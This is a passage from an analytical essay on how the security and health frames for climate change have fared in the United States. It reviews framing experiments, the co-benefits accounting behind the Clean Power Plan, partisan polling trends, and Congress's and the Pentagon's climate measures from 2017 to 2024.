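A second *Lancet* commission, in 2015, said that action on climate change could be the "greatest global health opportunity" of the century. The Lancet Countdown, an international group of researchers that grew out of the commission, has since published regular reports on health and climate. *The 2020 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* describes health effects on every continent, from dengue in South America to heatwaves in Australia. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (Romanello,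 Walawender and colleagues, 2024) warned of "record-breaking threats from delayed action". In the United States, several medical societies formed the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health in 2017, based at George Mason University in Virginia.

Edward Maibach, a communication researcher at that university, had spent years arguing for a health frame. In *Preparing a People*, a 2011 article on local health departments, he says that climate change threatens people and not only "plants, penguins, and polar bears". His strategy was again frame bridging. Parents already worry about asthma and city officials about heatwaves, so a doctor can link climate change to those worries without first winning an argument about the environment. Doctors would also lend the frame the trust people already placed in them, as retired admirals had done for the security frame.

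### Maibach's seventy readers

In *Reframing climate change as a public health issue*, Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues (2010) carried out an early test of whether a health frame would work. They knew of no earlier evidence that it would. When a previous survey asked Americans what came to mind when they thought of global warming, none mentioned a threat to people.

The researchers interviewed 74 adults between May and August 2009 and analysed 70 of the interviews. They found most of the participants among tourists on the National Mall in Washington and shoppers at an outlet mall in Maryland. They used a screening questionnaire to sort people into six groups they had identified in an earlier national survey, and recruited at least ten people from each group. The two most worried groups, the Alarmed and the Concerned, made up 18 and 33 percent of American adults. Another 19 percent were Cautious,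 12 percent were Disengaged and 11 percent were Doubtful. The remaining 7 percent, the Dismissive, denied that global warming was real.

Everyone read the same one-page essay of 18 sentences. It introduced global warming as a threat to health, described the harms, listed actions that would limit warming and improve health, and closed by repeating the theme. Readers marked the clear or helpful parts in green and the confusing or unhelpful parts in pink, then gave their general reaction. A sentence scored +1 for green and -1 for pink, so the essay could score from -18 to +18.

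The researchers expected every group except the Dismissive to respond well. The Alarmed and the Concerned clearly did, and the Alarmed gave the essay an average score of 9.3. The Cautious and the Disengaged had mixed responses, more favorable in their highlighting than in their general comments. The Doubtful showed no significant response in either direction. The Dismissive averaged minus 4.6, and about a third of their comments called the essay biased or alarmist.

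This was weaker support than the paper's favourable conclusion suggests. The frame was supposed to help most with people in the middle, but the clearest response came from the half of the population that was already worried. The study also had no comparison group reading a similar essay on polar bears or jobs, so it could not show whether people liked the health content or just the clear writing. A reader who finds a sentence helpful may still oppose a carbon tax. Maibach and colleagues called their work exploratory and planned a proper experiment. Later experiments have given mixed results, according to the review *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*.

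Five of the six groups rated the essay's passage on the health benefits of climate action significantly higher than its passage on the harms of warming, the Dismissive by the widest margin. All six groups liked the sentences about cleaner energy and about towns where people can walk and cycle, but they were less keen on advice to eat less beef. The benefits always came after the threats, so the order may explain some of the difference. Still, the researchers concluded that health professionals should probably talk less about the problem and more about solutions and their "co-benefits".

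### Cleaner air as a side effect

A co-benefit is a gain that a policy produces without directly targeting it. A coal-fired power station emits carbon dioxide, but also sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles (often called soot) in the air. Fine particles contribute to heart attacks, asthma and early deaths. Burning less coal reduces emissions of all these gases.

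Carbon dioxide lasts a very long time in the atmosphere and spreads across the planet, so cutting emissions from a power station in Ohio cools Ohio no more than India, and only slightly and over decades. The same cut also reduces fine particles, which wash out of the air within days or weeks, so people downwind breathe cleaner air almost at once. Most of the near-term health gain from cutting fossil fuels therefore comes from cleaner local air rather than a cooler climate. That gain doesn't depend on what other countries do, which makes it a useful response to the complaint that American cuts are pointless while China's emissions grow.

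Health accounted for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the estimated 2030 benefits of the Clean Power Plan, the August 2015 rule in which the Obama administration limited carbon dioxide from existing power stations. EPA expected the sector's emissions to fall to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Rogers (2015), in *Cost of EPA's Climate Plan?*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the official estimate for that year as $34 billion to $54 billion in benefits and $8.4 billion in costs. Lesser (2016), in *Missing Benefits, Hidden Costs*, a critical paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes the climate benefits as $20 billion, which leaves $14 billion to $34 billion for health.

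The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan*, published in 2018, explains how EPA calculated the plan's health benefits. EPA modelled how many tons of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides the plan would prevent, then multiplied the tons by an average value per ton for avoided illness and early death. It used separate values for the eastern states, the western states and California. Sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles, accounted for about 80 to 85 percent of the health total, and ozone for 6 to 12 percent. Almost all the value of reducing particles came from preventing early deaths.

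These figures rest on a different health argument from the endangerment finding. In 2009 EPA argued that a warmer climate would make people ill, partly by raising ozone levels, and it was unsure how warming would affect particles. In the 2015 figures, most of the health gain came from reducing particle pollution, and people would have received it even if carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate.

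### The dispute over counting co-benefits

Critics objected to using these gains to justify a climate rule. The Institute for Energy Research, a group that opposes such regulation, complained that much of the plan's net benefit came from health estimates while its effect on the climate would be close to nothing. A more serious argument is that the Clean Air Act already has programmes for fine particles and ozone, with limits that EPA sets to protect health. EPA can tighten those limits directly, and perhaps more cheaply, if further cuts are worth the money, and it should not use a carbon rule to make cuts that aren't. EPA also risks counting the same lives twice, once for the particle rules and again for the climate rule.

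Careful accounting can prevent double counting. EPA compared a future with the plan to one without it, so cuts that existing rules would have produced anyway should appear in both and cancel out. EPA had also faced a version of the argument that other laws should do the job. In 2009, commenters said existing ozone rules would prevent any harm from warming. EPA replied that states usually add controls only after pollution has exceeded the limit, and that these controls take from three to more than twenty years to work. At the time, 158 million Americans, about half the population, lived in counties that failed a national air standard. An analysis that counts all the costs of a rule should also count all its effects on people, including effects that were not the rule's purpose.

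The defenders have the stronger argument about accounting, and the plan's $20 billion in climate benefits exceeded its costs even without the co-benefits. The critics have a better point about policy design. A power company can fit a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, and keep burning coal. This would deliver most of the health gain but, like the navy's raised pier, leave carbon dioxide emissions almost unchanged.

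The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before it took effect. President Trump's EPA proposed repealing it in October 2017 and recalculated its benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's main analysis left out climate benefits outside the United States, so the case for the plan depended more on its health benefits. Several scenarios also reduced those health benefits by assuming that particles or ozone below certain levels do no harm. The new estimates of repeal's net effect in 2030 ranged from a loss of $28.3 billion to a gain of $14 billion. The agency based the repeal not on these estimates but on a claim that it had never had the legal authority to adopt the plan.

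## What experiments found about the two frames, 2010 to 2022

By 2010 advocates were using both the security and health frames, but they had little evidence about how the public would respond. In the best study of the health frame, Maibach and colleagues had 70 people mark up an essay, but there was no comparison group. Over the next twelve years, researchers tested both frames in controlled experiments. Health did better than security in some experiments and worse in others, and in several a new frame did not change what people wanted the government to do.

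### How a framing experiment works

In a typical experiment, researchers write several versions of a short article about climate change. One might stress asthma and heatwaves, and another failed states and flooded military bases. A computer randomly assigns each participant one version, so any differences between the groups in politics, age or other traits should be due to chance. Everyone then answers the same questions. If people who read the health version give more favourable answers on average, the article is the likely reason.

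The result also depends on whether the control group reads nothing, a neutral text or the usual environmental argument. A health article that does better than no article may still do no better than one about melting ice. A campaigner deciding whether to change the message mostly needs the comparison with the usual environmental argument.

Researchers also have to rule out luck, so they usually report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the texts had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when this value is below 0.05. Small experiments often miss small effects. If a frame raises support for a policy from 50 to 55 percent, an experiment with 350 readers in each group would detect this only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need roughly 1,600 readers per group,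 which few of these experiments had.

Finally, experiments measure different outcomes. Some record an emotion, others a belief or support for a policy, and a few record an action, such as signing a petition, but none of these is a vote. A participant who ticks "support" next to a clean-energy law does not have to pay for it or weigh it against taxes or crime. Someone who feels hopeful after reading about cycle paths may not support any law.

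### Hope and anger

An experiment in December 2010 compared the two frames directly, using a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 Americans. Each person read one of three articles of about 610 words, which presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. All three had the same structure and covered both the dangers of climate change and the benefits of acting. Participants clicked on sentences to show which made them feel hopeful and which made them angry. The researchers compared the counts across the six groups, from Alarmed to Dismissive, that Maibach and colleagues had used.

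The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the reverse. Of the health article's readers, 57 percent felt hopeful about a sentence on redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport. The Doubtful and Dismissive groups, who lean conservative, reacted most angrily to the security article. The two sentences that angered them most were one saying that the Pentagon considered global warming a key issue in its latest Quadrennial Defense Review and one calling efforts to limit warming a "win-win" that would also improve national security.

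This result was awkward for advocates who had expected the security frame to reach conservatives. The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt the article was using a value they cared about to sell them a cause they rejected. They may also have been angry at the experimenters for claims that did not seem credible. The researchers added that the reaction outside an experiment might depend on whether the messenger suited the message.

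The overall difference in hope between the frames was only marginally significant, and *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 studies of health frames, counts the experiment as finding no difference in hope. The finding on anger is statistically firmer but harder to interpret, because the Alarmed also got angriest over the security article, presumably at the danger and not at the writer. All the participants read something about climate change, so the experiment also could not show whether any of the articles was better than reading nothing on the subject.

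### Four frames and a denial message

McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, argued that earlier experiments had probably overestimated the power of frames by leaving out the opposing arguments people hear outside a survey. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Everyone read an invented news article, which mentioned a recent IPCC report and said that scientists and policymakers were urging cuts in greenhouse gases. Participants outside the control group read about 300 more words on why cuts would be good for the economy, national security, public health or the "stewardship of God's creation". Some participants in every group, including the control group, also read a closing 142-word summary of the usual claims of people who deny human-caused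 climate change.

The security argument did persuade people of its own point. On a seven-point scale, its readers rated the effect of emission cuts on national security one point higher than the control group did. When the denial passage followed, the gain fell to two-thirds of a point. The economic argument did slightly better. The health argument raised ratings of the effect on public health by only 0.36 points, and with the denial passage the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the health argument had less room to raise ratings. The published regression results imply that the control group already rated the health effects of emission cuts about a point higher than the security effects.

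None of the four frames had a significant positive effect on people's belief in climate change, their trust in climate science or their awareness of its consequences. Only the economic frame raised support for cutting emissions. Readers of the security article learned that lower emissions would be good for the country's defence, but their support for cuts did not noticeably rise. McCright and colleagues also found that people from military families, who made up nearly half the sample, responded much like everyone else, though they might have been expected to care more.

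The denial passage had a broader effect, although it was half as long. It lowered all four general measures, mostly among conservatives. In the statistical model of support for emission cuts, its effect is −0.76 plus 0.12 times a reader's political ideology score, which runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). That is a drop of 0.64 points for the most conservative readers, 0.28 for moderates, and practically no change for the most liberal. The sample was more liberal than the country, so the average drop among all Americans might be larger. But the denial passage always came last, which may have strengthened its effect.

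Other experiments found little effect from new frames even without an opposing message. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a combined 1,664 participants in the United States. They justified climate policy either conventionally, as a way to reduce the risks of climate change, or by its benefits for the economy, community life or health. They then measured participants' support for government policy, intentions to change their own behaviour, and willingness to take part in environmental causes. No other justification did reliably better than the conventional one, overall or among sceptics. In one experiment, the estimated effects on policy support among people who did not consider climate change serious were negative and fairly large, but not statistically significant.

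Bain and colleagues had reported in 2012 that economic and community frames could motivate people who denied climate change. Bernauer and McGrath tried to repeat this result in part of their study, deliberately using very similar wording, and offered two explanations for why their result differed. One is that most people have already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more paragraph has little effect, which researchers call being "pre-treated". The other is that journals may publish experiments that find an effect more readily than those that don't. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* similarly reports that articles on national security, human rights or the environment had no overall effect on how important people considered climate policy, though there was some variation by party and ideology.

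Bernauer and McGrath concluded that policymakers should keep climate risk as their main justification, because money and public attention are limited and a new message might crowd out the old one. Their evidence shows that the health argument did no better than the standard one, which governments and scientists had spent decades explaining, but not that talking about health is useless. The result is a good reason to keep the standard argument, but a doctor who is going to talk about health anyway loses nothing by mentioning the climate.

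### Who delivers the message

When retired officers took up climate change in 2007, observers thought the speakers mattered at least as much as the phrase "threat multiplier". *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this idea. In July 2018, 1,850 Mechanical Turk participants received an appeal for renewable energy and energy efficiency. One version stressed migration and conflicts over land and water, and the other stressed floods, droughts and wildfires. The appeal came from military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source. The experiment compared each appeal from a named source with the same appeal without one, so it measured the effect of the messenger, not the frame.

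Military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, both when they delivered the security version (p = 0.04) and when they delivered the environmental version (p = 0.01). But with the security version, they did not raise support for renewable-energy laws or the belief that climate change is happening. In McCright's experiment, too, people changed their minds about security but not about climate policy.

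Republican leaders had a wider influence. When they delivered the security message, belief that human-caused climate change is a hoax fell by nearly half a point, and support for renewable-energy laws rose, though only at p = 0.08. When they delivered the environmental message, Republican participants believed more strongly that climate change threatens the environment and that scientists agree about it. The same message from Democratic leaders made Republicans more likely to call climate change a hoax. Democrats hardly responded to any of the messengers, mostly because their scores were already close to the top of the scale.

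When climate scientists delivered the security message, participants became less likely to believe that climate change is happening and less supportive of renewable-energy laws. This result was more surprising, since surveys usually find that people trust climate scientists on this subject. Perhaps participants thought the scientists were straying outside their field, but the experiment didn't test this.

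Some of these individual results are probably flukes. With eight combinations of message and named source and seven outcomes, Bolsen and colleagues could make 56 comparisons in the full sample. If the messengers had no effect, five or six comparisons would pass the lenient threshold of p = 0.10 by chance. The paper reports about thirteen that passed, so at least one effect is probably real. But a single surprising result, such as the one for scientists, needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

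A climate appeal from Republican leaders is also harder to arrange in a campaign than in an experiment, where a headline can simply attribute it to them. A campaigner has to find leaders who will make the appeal and keep making it when their own supporters object.

### When the parties move in opposite directions

An average can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose 350 of 500 Democrats and 150 of 500 Republicans support a climate bill, for a total of 500 supporters. A new message then raises support by five percentage points among Democrats and lowers it by five among Republicans. The bill now has 375 Democratic and 125 Republican supporters, so the total is still 500. An experiment that reported only the total would show no effect, although the gap between the parties grew from 40 points to 50.

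In a district with more Democrats, say 600 to 400 Republicans, the same message would raise support slightly, from 540 to 550. It would hurt a bill that needs votes from both parties in a legislature. A message with the opposite effect, gaining Republicans and losing Democrats, would also leave total support unchanged in an evenly split district, but it would narrow the gap between the parties.

Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, found that second pattern. They noted that researchers had been vague about what a "national security frame" is, and compared three kinds. The energy-dependence frame had the strongest and most consistent effect, making Republicans' opinions on climate change more positive and Democrats' more negative. They concluded that communicators would have to tailor the frame to particular audiences, which is difficult when everyone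 can read the same speech.

The energy-dependence argument may appeal to Republicans because it relies little on climate science. It can also justify a different remedy, drilling for more domestic oil to reduce imports. A 2011 British experiment by Lockwood, which McCright and colleagues summarize, suggests that the argument's effect depends on the policy. Compared with a climate argument, an energy-security argument raised support for expanding renewable energy. It did not raise support for energy-efficiency rules or climate aid to developing countries, which are less obviously connected to energy supply.

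Eitel's undergraduate honours thesis at Indiana University, *Speaking through security or health*, found the first pattern for both security and health. In October and November 2021, Eitel surveyed 1,155 Americans and analysed the answers of the 1,080 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a health article, a security article or nothing. Eitel adapted both articles from the 2010 experiment on hope and anger. Participants then rated nine policies from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), including carbon-free electricity, public cooling centres and stronger infrastructure at military bases.

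| Change in average policy support, compared with reading nothing | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security article | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.22 |
| Health article | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.28 |

The three party groups were about the same size, so a simple average gives an overall effect of roughly +0.05 for the security article and −0.05 for the health article. As in the imaginary electorate, the overall average barely changed while the parties moved further apart. The differences are small on a four-point range, and each combination of party and article had only 107 to 128 people. The effects of the security article on Democrats (p = 0.004) and of the health article on Republicans (p = 0.017) are statistically significant at the 5% level, but the effect of the security article on Republicans (p = 0.077) is not.

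Eitel suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic had damaged the health frame. In the survey, 45 percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Independents had little or no confidence in public-health officials, compared with 17 percent of Democrats. The suspicion is plausible, because in 2010 the health article had angered the most sceptical readers less than the other two, and eleven years later an adapted version of it put Republicans off more than the security article did. But the first experiment measured an emotion and the second measured support for policies, so the pandemic may not be the whole explanation. *Their Economy and Our Health* (Chu and Yang, 2020) also found that a health frame divided liberals and conservatives more than an economic frame did.

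Republicans who had read no article supported some of the nine policies about as much as Independents did. On those policies, a gap between the two groups appeared only among people who had read an article linking the policies to climate change. This result is relevant to anyone who wants to protect a runway without arguing about the climate.

### Health messages in five countries

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where climate change divides the parties unusually sharply. In *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022) tested messages on 7,512 people in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in October 2020. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options whose features vary at random. Each of the 96 possible messages presented a threat or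 an opportunity related to health, the environment, the economy or migration, at a scale from the individual to the world, and taking effect now, in 2030 or in 2050. Participants saw five pairs and picked from each the message that would make them more likely to support climate policies. A feature that made no difference would appear in the chosen message about half the time.

People chose health messages significantly more than half the time in four of the five countries, all except Germany. They favoured environmental messages in all five, and economic messages had no significant effect in any. Health messages also appealed to people who were not concerned about climate change, though this result came mainly from China and the United States. The review by Chan and colleagues says the experiment showed that health beat the environment. Dasandi and colleagues do not claim that much, and the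 environmental argument that health was supposed to replace did at least as consistently well.

Dasandi and colleagues tested only one part of the security frame, the link to migration. Officials and retired officers had warned since 2007 that climate change would drive refugees towards rich countries. Messages about migration did worse than average in all five countries. This suggests that mass migration is a poor example to use when trying to win support for cutting emissions, though people may respond differently to flooded bases or dependence on foreign oil.

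The method somewhat overstates how persuasive all the messages were. Participants had to pick one of the two, so they could not say that both had no effect on them or made them more hostile. They also had to predict which message would persuade them, and people are not always good at this. The researchers got similar results when they excluded participants who would pay nothing for climate policies, but they acknowledged that this did not remove the problem. They also noted that the pandemic might have made people think about health more than usual. If Eitel is right, the pandemic may have helped the health frame with some audiences in 2020 and hurt it with American Republicans a year later.

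### From concern to action

Chan and colleagues published the most thorough review of the health frame in February 2026. They found 46 papers reporting 54 studies, with more than 183,000 participants in total. Thirty-seven of the studies were American. The texts, comparisons and outcomes differed too much to combine into a single estimate, so the team summarized the results in words and counted how often a health frame helped, without estimating by how much.

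In four of five experiments, people who had read a health message supported policy more than people who had read nothing or something unrelated. The advantage over an environmental message was less clear, with five experiments favouring health and four finding no difference. *Towards an understanding of when non-climate frames can generate public support*, one of the five that favoured health, presented a policy to reduce car use as a way either to limit climate change or to improve public health. The connection to health is easy to see, since people who drive less may walk more and breathe cleaner air.

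Behaviour was much harder to change. Four randomized experiments recorded whether participants took a political step such as clicking through to a petition. In two, the health message made no difference, and in the other two, people who read it were *less* likely to act than people who read a standard climate message. A field experiment with 335 members of the Canadian Parliament found no evidence that a health message prompted more posts in favour of climate action than an environmental one. *When Does Self Interest Motivate Political Engagement* argues that appealing to people's own interests can make them politically passive even as they report more concern in surveys. For example, a parent who has just read about asthma may feel that the family's health needs attention first.

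The health frame did consistently change self-protective behaviour. People who read about the health effects of air pollution were more likely to take steps such as checking the air quality. These steps are a form of individual adaptation, since actions like closing the windows on a smoggy day don't reduce emissions from power stations.

The evidence behind these counts is not strong. Only eight of the 44 randomized experiments met three or more of the review's five quality criteria. The others often fell short because their papers did not explain how researchers had assigned participants or whether they had checked that people read the text. The review also left out unpublished work. If Bernauer and McGrath were right that experiments that find no effect tend to stay unpublished, the counts are too favourable to the health frame.

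There is less research on the security frame than on the health frame. Eitel cites a 2020 survey of the field that found 281 studies of climate framing, of which 25 included a health frame and 18 a security frame. Those 18 may also have tested quite different messages under the same name, as Gainous and Merry showed. On the present evidence, a security message can convince people that climate change affects national security, especially if a military leader delivers it. The evidence that it makes them want lower emissions is weak, and whether any effect is positive or negative may depend on their party and on whether the text is about oil or refugees.

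### What one reading cannot show

In nearly all these experiments, people read one text once and answered questions straight afterwards. McCright and colleagues called their articles "single-dose" messages, and Bolsen and colleagues left the question of how long the effects last to later research. The effects could fade within days, or they could build up, since a real campaign repeats its message for years, though its opponents do the same. Researchers would have to question the same people again after weeks or months, and ideally expose them to opposing arguments in between. The Canadian field experiment at least observed what politicians did outside a survey, but such tests are rare.

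These experiments also provide little evidence about whether a frame survives a change of government. The retired officers of 2007 were speaking largely to senators and defence officials. The lawyers who challenged EPA needed the votes of five justices and a phrase in the Clean Air Act to support their case. Neither group had to persuade the general public, so a frame that fails in a survey may still lead to a law or a new office. A frame that succeeds in a survey may also lead to neither, because a legislature can ignore an attitude that voters hold weakly.

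Party leaders are probably the largest influence that an experiment misses when participants read a message only once. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, an appeal reassured Republicans about climate science when it named one party and made them more suspicious of it when it named the other, though the text was otherwise identical. Outside the survey, people hear from their party's leaders every week for years, and those leaders can change people's minds about the frame.

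## What governments did with the two frames, 2011 to 2024

Long-running polls also show the influence of party leaders. Since 1997 Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and whether warming will seriously threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime. The second question is close to the message of both frames, that climate change endangers people. If either frame had persuaded many Republicans, the gap between the parties should have narrowed, at least on that question.

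*Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) gives the figures for 1997 and 2008. The later figures come from Gallup (2021) and, for March 2026, from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Effects have begun: Democrats | Effects have begun: Republicans | Serious threat in my lifetime: Democrats | Serious threat in my lifetime: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
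| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 50% | 29% |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 67% | 11% |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 68% | 12% |

On the first question, the partisan gap grew from one point in 1997 to 35 points by March 2008, less than a year after the retired officers' report. That was too soon for either frame to have caused much of the increase. The gap was 37 points in 2016, but it reached 53 in 2021 and 54 in 2026. On the second question, Republicans moved towards the advocates' view until 2008 and then away from it. Fewer than half as many Republicans now expect a serious threat as did when the campaigns were new.

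The sociologist Riley Dunlap offered an explanation in a longer 2008 essay, *Climate-Change Views*. Until the mid-1990s, the two parties' supporters usually differed by only about 10 points on environmental spending. Dunlap argued that members of Congress split first and voters then followed cues from politicians and commentators. Conservative broadcasters such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the science and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Dunlap wondered whether John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008 and a supporter of emission limits, would persuade his party's voters to agree with him, but the later polls show no sign that he did.

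Democrats and Republicans are just as far apart on policy. In a Pew survey of March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Neither frame narrowed the gap, though a poll can't show whether it would have been even wider without them.

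### A Republican House keeps a climate clause

The security frame did better in Congress. House Republicans tried in 2016 to block Pentagon action on climate change. In 2017 Jim Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, proposed a clause for the annual defence policy law, the NDAA, that called climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States". The clause passed committee by unanimous voice vote, according to The Hill's *House defeats amendment to strip climate study from Defense bill*.

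On 13 July 2017 Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican and Army veteran, asked the full House to remove the bill's climate provision. He argued that other agencies already dealt with climate change and that commanders had Islamist extremists and North Korea to worry about, though he did not dispute that the climate was changing. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Florida Republican, replied that rising seas threatened military bases. Axios' *Dozens of Republicans side with Dems on climate vote* reports that the House rejected Perry's amendment by 234 votes to 185, with 46 Republicans voting against it. Trump signed the bill that December, according to Defense One's *Trump Just Signed a Dire Warning about Climate Change* (2017).

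This vote is the best evidence that the security frame could win Republican votes. Republicans controlled the House, and the 188 Democrats who voted to keep the clause could not have saved it alone. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes Down Amendments to Decouple Military from Climate Policy*, an account by opponents of the clause, notes that no Democrat voted with Perry. So all 185 votes to remove the clause came from Republicans, four in five of the Republicans who voted.

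Many of the other 46 probably needed little persuading. According to Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for climate legislation, 22 of them had already joined the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group on climate change. The security argument may have given these members a safe way to vote for something they already believed, which is useful to a campaign even though it doesn't change anyone's mind.

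The clause also required little. The defence secretary had to report within a year on the dangers climate change posed to bases over the next 20 years, list the ten most vulnerable, and describe possible "mitigations". Brunner (2017), in *Congress Adapts to Calamity*, observes that "mitigations" here meant ways of keeping bases working, which climate policy calls adaptation. Congress did not require the secretary to carry out any of these measures, although the same law required policies on cyber operations and fighting in space. Brunner thought Congress had deliberately left out emissions.

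Even so, the clause had some legal use. Legal Planet's *The Story of a Quiet Legal Breakthrough* (2018) argued that the new law protected the Pentagon's existing climate work, which a Trump directive had threatened.

### Trump's first term

James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told senators in early 2017 that climate change was "impacting stability in areas of the world where our troops are operating today". Advocates quoted him often because he was a retired Marine general serving a president who had called global warming a hoax. But Mattis was answering written questions from Democratic senators, and his answers became public only after someone gave them to ProPublica. He had held the view since at least 2010, when he approved a planning document that listed climate change among future security threats.

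Mattis's own National Defense Strategy of January 2018 concentrated on Russia and China and did not mention climate change, as Chapkis (2018) reported in *Secretary of Defense Announces National Defense Strategy*. Trump's National Security Strategy, released the month before, did not list climate change as a threat either, although he had signed the law calling it a direct threat only days earlier. According to Scientific American's *Trump Drops Climate Threats from National Security Strategy*, Trump said the real danger came from regulations that held back the economy and energy production.

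The intelligence agencies kept warning about climate change. Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, included it in the 2017 threat assessment, the agencies' yearly public report to Congress. The Center for Climate and Security (2018), a Washington group that promotes the security frame, judged the warning stronger in the next edition, the first prepared entirely under Trump. That edition said that warming and other environmental trends were likely to fuel discontent "and possibly upheaval". The US Intelligence Community (2019) again expected climate change to increase competition for resources and economic distress. The agencies dropped the subject only in 2025, according to Waldman (2025).

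The frame disappeared quickly from documents that expressed the president's own priorities and lasted in those that career analysts or Congress wrote. An initiative that depended on a presidential order did worse. In September 2016 Obama ordered more than a dozen agencies to consider climate change in national-security planning, and a follow-up plan gave them 60 days to form a working group. In March 2017 ProPublica found no sign of the group, though it could not tell whether the White House had stopped the agencies from forming it or the new administration had not filled enough posts.

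Congress meanwhile kept adding to the law. Winston & Strawn's *Defense Spending Bill Requires Military to Prepare for Climate Change* (2018) explains that the NDAA Trump signed in August 2018 required the master plan of every major base to consider "energy and climate resiliency". The version for 2020 had ten provisions on climate security. Democrats controlled the House by then, but the bill still had to get through the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose Republican chairman, James Inhofe, had written a book calling global warming a hoax. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Given Authority To Defend Against Climate Change* took this as a sign of growing support, but it also shows that the provisions were modest enough for someone who rejected the science to accept.

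### The expansion under Biden

In 2021 Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called climate change "an existential threat to our nation's security", according to Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops*. The retired officers of 2007 had avoided such strong claims. Austin's statement was a securitizing move, but no exceptional measures followed, only the usual plans and budget requests.

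The plans covered emissions as well as resilience. The Department of Defense (2022) said in its sustainability plan that it needed both adaptation and mitigation. The Army aimed to have an all-electric fleet of light non-combat vehicles by 2027. The Navy set targets for cutting its emissions, and a Marine Corps supply base in Georgia became the military's first "net-zero" base, according to Federal News Network's *Navy cutting back emissions, moving toward green vehicles in coming years*. In April 2023 the Department of Defense (2023) published a plan to reduce emissions across its bases and operations.

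The Pentagon's spending requests also grew. It set them out in *Meeting the Climate Challenge* (2022) and *Enhancing Combat Capability* (2023).

| Climate-related budget request | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and adaptation of bases | $1.97 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Research and technology | $0.81 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Energy efficiency of existing ships, aircraft and vehicles | $0.25 billion | $0.11 billion |
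| Exercises and disaster planning | $0.03 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Total | $3.06 billion | $5.13 billion |

The Center for Climate and Security (2022) found $617 million in similar categories for fiscal year 2022, which would mean the total grew eightfold in two years. But it warned that the categories' contents had changed, so part of the growth came from counting more things as climate spending. The 2024 list includes a water treatment plant at Quantico, Virginia, two childcare centres designed to save energy, and $654 million for energy-saving contracts, some of which the services had signed years before. Both totals were requests, which Congress could cut. Even the larger one was only about 0.6 percent of a defence budget of roughly $850 billion.

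The wording of the two documents suggests that officials expected opposition. In 2022 the Pentagon described its projects as "mission essential" and said they would "provide climate benefits". In 2023 it kept the first phrase, dropped the second, and moved the word "climate" from the main title to the subtitle. By then Republicans had taken control of the House. Officials probably hoped that a budget for combat capability would be easier to defend than one for the climate, and for many of the projects the new title was at least as accurate. A hybrid vehicle, for example, is quieter than an ordinary one and needs less fuel. Sherri Goodman, who had popularized the term "threat multiplier", wrote that one soldier died for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan.

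The emissions work was small compared with the problem. The Department of Defense (2021) put its fiscal year 2019 emissions at 55 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines the warming effects of different gases. Sources other than bases produced 62 percent of this. According to GAO's *Environmental Sustainability* (2023), the Pentagon produces more than half of the federal government's emissions, but the United States as a whole emitted about 6.5 billion tons in 2019. Eliminating all military emissions would therefore have lowered the national total by less than one percent. These figures don't include any reductions elsewhere if military orders made batteries or cleaner engines cheaper for everyone else, as they might have.

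### Did the expansion tie the frame to Democrats?

At first Congress supported the new work. A National Defense Authorization Act passed in the last weeks of Trump's first term had required the Pentagon to report ten years of its emissions. The next one, which Biden signed, required it to submit a plan to reduce them, according to Veterans For Peace's *Tracking Federal Climate Efforts*. The second act also wrote parts of Biden's executive orders into statute, and the Center for Climate and Security (2022) expected this to help them outlast the administration.

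After Republicans won the House, it voted in 2023, by a margin of one, to block money for Biden's climate orders. The House Appropriations Committee, which sets programme funding, proposed cuts to base resilience, energy research and hybrid vehicles. John Conger, a former Pentagon official who later ran the Center for Climate and Security, records in *Climate Security Provisions in the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* and earlier posts that negotiators removed the block from the final law.

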